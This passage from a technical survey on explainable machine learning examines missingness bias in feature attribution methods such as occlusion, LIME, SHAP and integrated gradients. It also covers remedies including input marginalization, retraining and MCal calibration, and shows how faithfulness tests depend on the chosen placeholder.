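Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class c, and q(c) is the share after the researchers hide randomly chosen features. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two shares are the same for every class.

Suppose a model calls 500 of 1,000 complete scans healthy and 500 tumours. With half of each scan hidden, it calls 800 healthy and 200 tumours. With natural logarithms, the bias is

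0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

For the same 500 and 500 on complete scans, other shifts give these values:

| Share called "healthy" after occlusion | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.082 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.368 |

The measure grows roughly with the square of the shift, so small shifts barely change it. Its value also depends on what fraction of the input is hidden, so a reported value is hard to interpret without that fraction.

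### What the measure misses

The bias can be zero even when many predictions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. For example, if occlusion turns 300 of the 500 "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and 300 of the 500 "healthy" predictions into "tumour", 60% of the predictions change but the class shares stay the same.

The measure also counts only predicted classes, whereas attribution scores usually depend on probabilities. A placeholder that lowers the probability of a tumour from 0.95 to 0.55 in every scan adds 0.40 to every occlusion score, but it doesn't change the measure because the predicted class is still "tumour".

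The measure can also indicate a bias where there is none. Suppose 50 of 100 scans contain a small tumour, and a model detects every visible tumour. Covering a random half of each scan hides about 25 of the tumours. The model then answers "tumour" 25 times and "healthy" 75 times, which is correct for what remains visible, but the measure gives 0.131. The figure for the real brain scans in Sridhar and colleagues' experiments is 0.118. Hidden tumours can't fully explain that result, because the experiments still found a skew towards "healthy" when the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, were left uncovered. But the measure can't separate the effect of hiding tumours from a bias caused by the placeholder.

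### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a study that used photographs. They compared a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete grid of pixels, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped the tokens for the transformer, keeping the original position codes of the remaining patches.

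With half of each image blacked out, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The transformer kept most of its original predictions, and when one changed, the new class was usually close in meaning to the original.

The bias made LIME explanations nearly useless for the ResNet. Jain and colleagues computed them with eight placeholder colours and found that the top regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than random regions would. They then removed the highest-scoring regions to see how fast the predictions changed. Random scores did about as well as the ResNet's own LIME scores, but for the transformer, its own scores clearly did best.

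The transformer's explanations didn't vary with the colour because dropping a token involves no colour. The main comparison also changes both the network and the way of hiding. The test of the transformer's own scores against random ones is therefore better evidence for dropping tokens than the agreement between colours.

### Sampling plausible replacements

Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed a remedy for text in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization* (2020). "Marginalization" means averaging the model's output over the values that the hidden part could plausibly have had:

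output with xᵢ hidden = Σ over values v of p(v | rest of the input) · f(x with xᵢ = v)

Consider the restaurant review "The service was slow", in which we want to score "slow". A language model trained to fill in masked words supplies candidates with their probabilities, the classifier processes each completed sentence, and we take the weighted average:

| Candidate | Probability of the word | Classifier's probability of "favourable" | Product |
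|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| friendly | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| excellent | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The average is 0.55, so "slow" scores 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45. Every sentence that the classifier received was an ordinary one.

Conditional Shapley values apply the same idea to sets of features. They define v(S) as the model's average output over the hidden features, given the values of the features in S. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) is an early example.

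Averaging over plausible completions removes any systematic shift in the average output if the probabilities are right. In the example of the 100 scans, 75 show no tumour after occlusion, but 25 of those had one before. Averaging gives each of the 75 a tumour probability of 25/75, or 33%. The 25 scans with a visible tumour stay near 100%, so the average over all 100 is still 50%. But the measure based on predicted classes remains at 0.131, because 33% still counts as "healthy".

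The drawback, as with RuleNet's MASKED embedding, is that the other inputs can reveal the hidden value. Imagine a table that records a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model that uses only the Celsius column. Risk rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius, the average patient is at 37 °C, and ours is at 39 °C. The two ways of sampling give very different scores:

| Replacement values | Score | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
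|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn given the other column | Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn given the other column | Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drawn independently | Occlusion or Shapley value | 0.2 | 0 |

When we hide the Celsius reading, the Fahrenheit column determines it exactly, so the only plausible replacement is the original 39 °C, and occluding it doesn't change the prediction. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two columns, although the model never uses the Fahrenheit column. Independent draws correctly credit the Celsius column, but they produce impossible rows, such as a patient at both 39 °C and 98.6 °F.

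Correlated columns or words cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The method also needs a second model to supply the probabilities, and its errors affect the scores. With ten candidates per word, a 25-word review takes 250 runs of the classifier instead of 25.

### Training on occluded inputs

A developer can instead hide random parts of the training examples, so that occluded inputs resemble the training data. RuleNet's MASKED embedding and Steerling's mask token are learned this way.

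Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with a random half of the patches removed. The ResNet's predictions then stayed the same until many more patches were removed, and its own LIME scores outperformed the alternatives. Retraining made little difference to the transformer, which already worked well with dropped tokens.

Chen and colleagues' objection to retraining without a feature applies here too, because retraining produces a different model. In the example of the two temperature columns, the original model uses only Celsius. If training hides each column half the time, the new model has to learn to use Fahrenheit whenever Celsius is absent. Its scores will correctly show that Fahrenheit matters to the new model, even though the original model ignores it.

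After retraining, the other inputs can still reveal the hidden value. Retraining also takes time. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train a ResNet-50.

### Models that can ignore an input

Transformers can run without some of their tokens, and several methods use this to handle missing values in tables. *Imputation-free Learning of Tabular Data with Missing Values using Incremental Feature Partitions* (2025) adds two attention masks to a transformer so that missing values never enter the computation. In a doctoral dissertation, Caruso presents NAIM ("Not Another Imputation Method"), which uses masked attention and randomly hides inputs during training.

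A model that can run without an input hasn't necessarily learned to predict without it. XGBoost, for example, has branches for missing values, which *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) calls default paths. If no training row has a missing value, sending missing values left or right fits the data equally well, so the software uses an arbitrary default.

Such accidents can add up. A model might have ten splits, each of which adds 0.3 to the log-odds of cancer on its right branch and subtracts 0.3 on its left. If every empty field goes left, a row with all its values hidden gets log-odds of −3, or a cancer probability of about 5%. Average values would probably go left at some splits and right at others.

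### MCal: correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy, MCal, leaves the model as it is and corrects the results. It works on the logits, the raw numbers that a classifier gives each class before softmax turns them into probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a set of complete inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Hide random features of the same inputs, run the classifier again and record the logits z.
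3. Fit a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected logits, Wz + b, predict the class from step 1.
4. Give the explainer the classifier with this correction in place of the original classifier.

In step 3, the fit minimises the average of

−log(corrected probability of the class predicted on the complete input)

In an illustration from Sridhar and colleagues, a classifier gives an occluded scan with a tumour a 70% probability of "healthy" and 30% of "tumour". The correction changes these probabilities to 40% and 60%. Adding 1.25 to the tumour logit would be enough to produce this change. The matrix W can also scale the logits or let the logit for one class affect another.

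With m classes there are only m² + m numbers to fit, so a question with four possible answers needs 20. The loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In the researchers' tests of different sample sizes, no fit took more than five seconds.

The bias usually grows with the share of features hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share, such as 10% or 20%. The explainer then uses the correction for the share closest to what it has hidden.

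### Results on eight medical datasets

They tested MCal on three kinds of model:

| Data | Datasets | Model | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Brain MRI, CheXpert (chest X-rays), BreakHis (breast tissue) | Vision transformer | Black patches |
| Text | MedQA, MedMCQA (exam questions) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The string "UNKWORDS" for each word |
| Tables | PhysioNet, Breast Cancer, CTG (heart rate of the fetus) | XGBoost | Column mean |

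"UNKWORDS" is a made-up word rather than a special token. Llama's tokenizer probably splits it into several pieces, so replacing a word with it may also lengthen the text.

The researchers compared MCal with five alternatives:

- **Replacement** uses the mean pixel colour for images, deletes words from text and fills in the mean for tables.
- **Retraining** fine-tunes the model on inputs with each feature hidden half the time.
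- **Architecture** uses attention masks in the two transformers and XGBoost's native handling of NaN.
- **Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one number.
- **Platt scaling** gives each logit its own multiplier and constant.

These are the results, averaged over different shares of hidden features, from the review manuscript of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Lower is better:

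| Dataset | No remedy | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.1700 | 0.027 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
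| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.1520 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets and cut it by a factor of at least 15 on all of them. Retraining did best on the brain scans and nearly matched MCal on PhysioNet, but it barely reduced Llama's bias.

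MCal's lead is partly due to how the methods were trained and compared. MCal learns to reproduce the class predicted on the complete input, and the measure checks whether the proportions of predicted classes have changed. Using a different placeholder or an attention mask involves no such fitting. MCal also had a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features, whereas the retrained model had to handle every fraction. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than the retrained model. After longer training, the retrained model sometimes also beat the version of MCal with separate corrections.

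### When ignoring an input makes things worse

Hiding values with NaN, which XGBoost handles natively, doubled the bias on Breast Cancer, from 0.102 to 0.213, and nearly tripled it on CTG, from 0.106 to 0.285. If the training data had few or no gaps, XGBoost's default paths for missing values would be arbitrary, which would explain the increase. On PhysioNet, NaN reduced the bias to 0.081, which fits the same explanation if the training data kept the gaps common in hospital records. Anyone who plans to hide values with NaN should therefore first check that the training data had enough missing values.

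Attention masks worked much better for Llama on MedQA, where they reduced the bias from 0.161 to 0.027. For the vision transformers, they helped only slightly on two datasets and made the bias worse on the brain scans. The vision result is surprising given Jain and colleagues' results with dropped tokens. One possible reason is that hiding half of a medical scan often hides the only sign of disease, while a half-hidden photograph of a dog usually still shows part of the dog. The measure would then count lost evidence as bias, however well the model ignores the hidden patches.

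### Two conditions called mean imputation

For tabular data, Sridhar and colleagues describe both the ordinary placeholder and the "replacement" alternative as mean imputation. Yet the first two columns of results differ, with values of 0.102 and 0.144 for Breast Cancer and 0.106 and 0.070 for CTG. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Chance is an unlikely cause. Temperature scaling gives exactly the same figures as no remedy on all three tables, which suggests that the researchers evaluated both on the same occluded rows. The two kinds of mean imputation probably differed in some way, perhaps in the rows used to compute the means. Until that is clear, the replacement results for tables don't establish whether a mean is a good placeholder. They show that an undocumented detail can change the bias by around 40%, which is still small next to the effect of MCal.

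### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This can't change which logit is largest, so it can't change the predicted class or this measure of bias. The small differences from the first column on images and MedQA could come from different random occlusions. The difference on MedMCQA (0.781 instead of 0.189) is too large for that and looks like an error or an unusual fit.

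The comparison with Platt scaling is also puzzling. Breast Cancer has two classes, and for two classes XGBoost normally outputs a single logit ℓ. Platt scaling and MCal can then make exactly the same corrections, of the form aℓ + c, yet the result is 0.108 for Platt scaling and 0.00002 for MCal. The gap probably comes from how the researchers fitted the two. For example, they may have fitted Platt scaling to complete inputs, as is usual. If so, what matters is fitting the correction to occluded inputs, and the larger matrix might matter little.

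Temperature scaling can still improve attribution scores, because it changes the probabilities. Suppose a model gives occluded inputs a logit of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, but is right only 73% of the time. Dividing the logit by 3 gives 1, which corresponds to 73%. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) introduces ReCalX, which divides the logits by a temperature that depends on how much of the input is hidden. ReCalX typically added only milliseconds per explanation. It made the probabilities more accurate and the explanations more robust, although the measure in the table would not show any improvement.

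### What MCal rewards

MCal is always trained to match the prediction on the complete input, even if the hidden part was the only reason for that prediction. When a black patch completely covers a tumour, MCal's loss is still lowest if it outputs "tumour".

MCal can't always do so, because it receives only the logits. Among our 100 scans, the classifier produces the same logits for the 25 with a covered tumour as for the 50 healthy ones, so the best MCal can do is give all 75 a tumour probability of 33%. Suppose the uncorrected classifier gives these scans 2% and a scan with a visible tumour 98%. Covering the tumour then produces a score of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 without MCal and 0.98 − 0.33 = 0.65 with it.

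Both scores are defensible. The first measures how the classifier responds to a scan without a visible tumour, while the second uses an estimate of the classifier's prediction on the whole scan. If swelling around the tumour also affects the logits, MCal can use the swelling to recover the original prediction, and the score for the tumour falls further. The two temperature columns have the same problem.

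A correction that always restored the original prediction would have zero bias and a perfect loss. It would also make every occlusion score close to zero, because hiding a feature would never change the prediction. A low bias is therefore not enough to show that a correction has improved the explanations.

Sridhar and colleagues' other tests partly address this. On the brain scans, MCal improved the sufficiency of both LIME and SHAP, meaning that the top-scoring patches alone came closer to supporting the original prediction. But removing those patches also reduced the model's confidence less than before. Sridhar and colleagues count this smaller drop as greater robustness, while DeYoung and colleagues call the drop comprehensiveness and take a lower value to mean a worse explanation. A correction that favours the original prediction would probably produce both changes, whether or not the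 scores had become more accurate.

Accuracy rose for most proportions of hidden features, so the correction recovers information that the placeholder obscured. In an artificial example with three classes, accuracy rose from 59% to 93%. The review manuscript adds that wrong predictions on complete inputs can occasionally distort MCal's correction, because it is fitted to those predictions rather than to the true labels.

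### When a correction changes the ranking

As with padding and mask tokens, even a large bias leaves the ranking of the features unchanged if it shifts every occlusion score equally. For a model with one logit, MCal's correction aℓ + c can't change ordinary occlusion's ranking of the features as long as a is positive, but it changes the size of the scores and perhaps their signs.

The same is true of Shapley values computed from logits if the correction only adds a constant that depends on the number of hidden features. The ranking can change when the correction scales the logits by a factor that depends on that number, when it mixes several classes, or when the explainer averages probabilities instead of logits.

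In an example with several classes, Sridhar and colleagues applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini on a MedQA question about which of four drugs to choose. After the correction, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" became more important, and "suprapubic", which only describes where the pain was, became less so. Blood in the urine is a well-known side effect of cyclophosphamide, one of the four options, so the new scores look more sensible to a doctor. But the researchers say experts would still need to check them, and a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

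MCal needs the model's logits, which many commercial language models don't provide. It also works better for a short list of answers than for free text. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix W would have more than 16 billion entries, twice the number of parameters in the Llama model used in the experiments. Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal of W when there are many classes. That reduces the number of values to 256,000, including b, but it turns MCal into the form of Platt scaling they tested, fitted to occluded inputs.

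## Can tests that also hide inputs show which placeholder is right?

Faithfulness tests such as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the log-odds change are meant to show whether attribution scores reflect what the model relied on. They also hide part of the input and measure the change in the output, so the tester has to choose what, if anything, replaces the hidden part. The same is true of the tests on tables, where Haug and colleagues filled in noise and BASED-XAI used valid categories. If the explanation and the test use the same placeholder, a good result may only reflect that match.

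The problem is clearest when a test hides a single input. Occlusion gives the highest score to the input whose replacement lowers the output most. If the tester then replaces the top-scoring input with the same placeholder, no other method can produce a larger fall, whatever the placeholder is, because occlusion has already found the largest one. When a test hides several inputs together, another method can do better because the inputs interact, but occlusion still has an advantage.

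### Two placeholders, two winners

Consider the blue item from the shop example, which has a predicted probability of 0.60. Hiding its colour gives 0.20 with code 0 (red) and 0.55 with the missing category, while hiding its size always lowers the output by 0.10. Explanation A comes from occlusion with code 0 and ranks colour first. Explanation B comes from occlusion with the missing category and ranks size first. A test hides the top feature of each explanation and counts the larger fall as better:

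| Placeholder for colour in the test | Fall for A (colour hidden) | Fall for B (size hidden) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 0 (red) | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| Missing category | 0.05 | 0.10 | B |
| Average over all colours | 0.18 | 0.10 | A |

Each explanation scores best when the test uses the same placeholder as the explanation. Testing with the average over all colours adds a third comparison, with an item of typical colour, so it isn't a neutral way to judge between the other two.

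*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) warns that deletion test results depend on how the tester removes the tokens, and advises comparing methods under identical conditions. This is necessary but not enough, because every row of the table treats A and B identically and the winner still changes from row to row.

Their own method hides a token in a prompt by averaging over the whole vocabulary. It weights each possible replacement by how well it fits the rest of the prompt, and uses the language model itself to calculate the weights:

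score(i) = log p(response | prompt) − log Σ over tokens v of p(v | rest of the prompt) · p(response | prompt with v in position i)

Shilpika and colleagues tested a method that scores tokens by replacing them. On six models and seven prompts, it usually did better than five other methods or came close to the best. But their deletion test also replaced tokens, which may favour this method.

They also used a test called infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict the change in output when random inputs are altered. It can have the same problem. For the investor with 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂, a zero baseline gives scores of 105,000 and 10,000. These scores predict the change exactly if the tester sets either investment to zero. If the tester instead substitutes a typical client's holdings, the output falls by 21,000 for x₁ and rises by 10,000 for x₂. The scores then look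 badly wrong, although they are correct for the comparison with zero.

### A clue in Enguehard's tables

Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its results should be the same in Enguehard's mask and padding sets. For BERT on SST2, however, the log-odds change differed between the two. The full results show how far this pattern extends:

| Reviews | Model | Log-odds change, mask set | Log-odds change, padding set | Comprehensiveness, mask set | Comprehensiveness, padding set |
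|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.412 | −0.402 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −0.199 | −0.318 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.263 | −0.454 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.153 | −0.189 | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.089 | −0.216 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.291 | −0.654 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.257 | −0.152 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
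| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.121 | −0.211 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.438 | −0.806 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency hardly change. But for BERT and RoBERTa, the log-odds change is 1.6 to 2.4 times as large in the padding set. For DistilBERT, it shifts in no consistent direction.

This fits the earlier suspicion that the log-odds test itself used a different token in each run, since in Sanyal and Ren's design it replaces words while the other two tests delete them. Enguehard doesn't state which token this test used, so the explanation is an inference. The runs also seem to have differed in some other small way, since RoBERTa's comprehensiveness on SST2 rose from 0.076 to 0.085.

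If the inference is right, the test's result for BERT on SST2 depends on the placeholder. Replacing words with the mask token left about 77% of the original probability, while replacing the same words with the padding token left about 64% (geometric means).

Log-odds results from the two sets are then not comparable. With SIG, for example, BERT's comprehensiveness and sufficiency on Rotten Tomatoes were both better with the mask token (0.390 against 0.360 for comprehensiveness, and 0.349 against 0.393 for sufficiency, where lower is better). The log-odds change was slightly better with padding (−1.55 against −1.52). The stronger effect of padding in the test may have hidden the mask token's advantage as a baseline.

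A fuller experiment would test each baseline with both tokens. If the mask baseline did better both times, sharing a token with the test couldn't explain its lead. If each baseline did better only when the test used its own token, the test would mainly be detecting whether the tokens matched.

### The same scores under a different test

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark that varied only the test's placeholder. Their methods, the Scopes, score a token by how strongly a small change in its embedding would affect the output. The Semantic Scope measures the effect on the logit of a chosen word, the Fisher Scope the effect on the whole predicted distribution, and the Temperature Scope the effect on the model's confidence. None of them needs a baseline. The benchmark compares them with gradient times input and with integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline.

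It covers two sizes each of Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. One task, LAMBADA, is to predict the last word of a story passage, and the other is to predict the last word of an English translation from German. For each of 1,000 passages per task, the researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct word. They then repeated the test with visible padding tokens. More negative values are better, and the standard errors are about 0.01 to 0.02:

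| Model and task | Placeholder in the test | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.35 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 | −2.24 | −1.86 |
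| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zeros | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.99 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.46 |

On Llama and Qwen, a Scope was the best method with either placeholder. Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result is robust, since a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and task with padding, and in 11 of the 12 with zeros. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on comparing the best of three Scopes with the best of two older methods.

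On Gemma, the ranking depended on the placeholder. In translation with the 4B model, integrated gradients was clearly best when the test used zeros, which are also the method's baseline. With padding, it tied for last with the Semantic Scope, and the Temperature Scope went from last to first. We would expect this pattern if a method scored better when its baseline matched the test's placeholder. But on LAMBADA with the 1B model, integrated gradients was far behind with zeros and tied for first with padding, so a match doesn't guarantee a good result. This may be partly because integrated gradients was inaccurate in these models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to distortions near the zero end of its path.

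With padding, the test could also barely separate good explanations from bad ones for the smaller Gemma model. In translation, hiding random tokens lowered the log-probability by 0.85, and hiding the tokens that the best method ranked highest lowered it by 1.04, so most of the drop came from hiding any tokens at all.

The 4B model shows a different problem. On LAMBADA, hiding the Fisher Scope's top tokens did far more damage with zeros (1.81) than with padding (0.52), while hiding random tokens did about the same damage with either (0.29 and 0.25). If the test measured only the loss of the tokens' information, the placeholder should matter little for the top tokens too. Zeros evidently do extra damage at some of the positions the Fisher Scope ranks highly. One of these may be the start of the text, which gets a lot of attention in many models.

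The padding test also has a weakness. Liu and colleagues avoided start and end tokens as placeholders because these can attract too much attention, but Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token.

### Retraining before the test

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called remove-and-retrain. It replaces the pixels with the highest attribution scores in every training and test image with an average colour, then trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model has seen the placeholder in training, a fall in its accuracy should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

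After the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a retrained model still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on complete images. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores in this test.

Retraining has the drawback of producing a different model. In the example with two temperature columns, if a tester removes the Celsius column and retrains, the new model can use Fahrenheit instead and loses no accuracy. An explanation that correctly ranked Celsius first for the original model would then appear to have failed.

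Another problem is that the shape of the hidden region can reveal the label, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows. For example, if an explainer always hides the first word of favourable reviews and the last word of unfavourable ones, a retrained model can read the label from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high even if the hidden words mattered. The paper's alternative, Remove and Debias, fills in hidden pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the gap harder to detect. It also avoids retraining.

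Hase, Xie and Bansal studied this problem for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. But on out-of-distribution inputs, a model's output also depends on things like its random initial weights. For example, the three versions of the "Amount" model agreed on every real row but not on an all-zero vector. Both the scores and the tests of those scores can therefore vary for reasons unrelated to the data.

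Their remedy is to include texts with hidden words in the original training, so that the model being explained is also the model being tested. This avoids the change of model in remove-and-retrain, but it doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. It also can't show which placeholder is right, because the developer has in effect already chosen one during training. For example, training on mask tokens makes a test with mask tokens realistic, but not a test with padding.

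### Comparing scores with labelled words

A tester can avoid placeholders by comparing the top-scoring words with words that people consider important. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) used both this comparison and placeholder tests on language models they had fine-tuned to classify texts. Their method, which shares the paper's name, scores tokens by how the model's internal vectors change as it processes the text. The lists of important words came from GPT-4.1 and, on a sample, agreed fairly well with two human annotators' rankings.

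For hateful posts, the two tests disagreed on two of the three models. Recall is the share of listed words among the top ten, and the fall in accuracy comes from replacing the top words with blank spaces. Higher is better for both:

| Model | Method | Recall | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | DMDINTEL | 0.64 | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Principal components | 0.60 | 56.9% |
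| Qwen3 4B | DMDINTEL | 0.64 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Principal components | 0.60 | 47.8% |

DMDINTEL found the most listed words, but hiding its top words did the least damage. Joshi and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients concentrates on a few toxic keywords and misses words that matter in context. That could be true, but the blank spaces might also disturb the model more in some positions than in others.

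The annotators' lists can't show which of these explanations is right, because they record which words ought to matter to a reader. A classifier may rely on a word that no annotator would pick, and a faithful explanation should then include it. The planted shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues are better evidence because the researchers knew which tokens determined the label and could check the scores without hiding anything.

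### When two placeholders agree

When the correct attributions are unknown, an analyst can compute the scores with several placeholders and see which conclusions change. Agreement is stronger evidence when the placeholders differ enough that they could have produced different conclusions. In a standardised column, zero is the mean, so using both tests only one placeholder. Similarly, a zero vector is almost the same as an unused token whose embedding has shrunk to nearly zero.

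Agreement can also follow from the formula being explained. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses integrated gradients to divide a topic's popularity on the social network Bluesky among its users. One of its measures of popularity is

log(1 + H), where H = A · B · C

Here A, B and C are averages over all users of their followers, posts and replies received, each on a logarithmic scale. The paper compares three baselines for 10,000 users and reports the rank correlation between the resulting scores (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order):

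| Baselines compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Zero and the average user | 1.00 |
| Zero and each user's own first day | 0.08 |
| The average user and each user's own first day | 0.08 |

The paper concludes that zero and the average are both valid choices. But their agreement follows from the formula. For a given day, let s be the sum of a user's three figures, each divided by its average over all n users, so that an average user has s = 3. The scores are then

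- zero baseline: s · log(1 + H) / (3n)
- average baseline: (s − 3) · H / (n(1 + H))

Both scores rise with s, so they rank the users in the same order whatever the data. Their signs can still differ. For example, a user with s = 2 has a positive score with the zero baseline and a negative one with the average.

Of the three baselines, only the first-day baseline could easily have changed the order, and it did. Follower counts are fixed for the whole fortnight in this dataset, so they always equal their first-day values and contribute nothing to the scores. This is the same blind spot described in earlier sections. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* attributes the difference to greater sensitivity to daily fluctuations, but the loss of the follower counts' contribution probably explains a large part of it.

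A check is more informative if it uses placeholders with different weaknesses. For a colour column, an analyst could try both a missing category that appeared in the training data and random valid colours. If colour ranks first with both, the ranking is unlikely to be caused by a quirk of the missing category or by the impossible combinations that random colours can create.

Even then, the two placeholders may share an error. With the two temperature columns, a mask token learned in training and replacement values drawn to fit the other column would both give Celsius an occlusion score near zero, and more placeholders of this kind would repeat the error.

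Disagreement between the scores doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. The investor's x₂ contributed 10,000 compared with investing nothing and −10,000 compared with a typical client, and both figures are correct. The disagreement does show that "x₂ raised the prediction" is incomplete until the analyst adds "compared with investing nothing". Averaging the two scores would give zero, which hides the disagreement, and the average would change if the analyst added another baseline.
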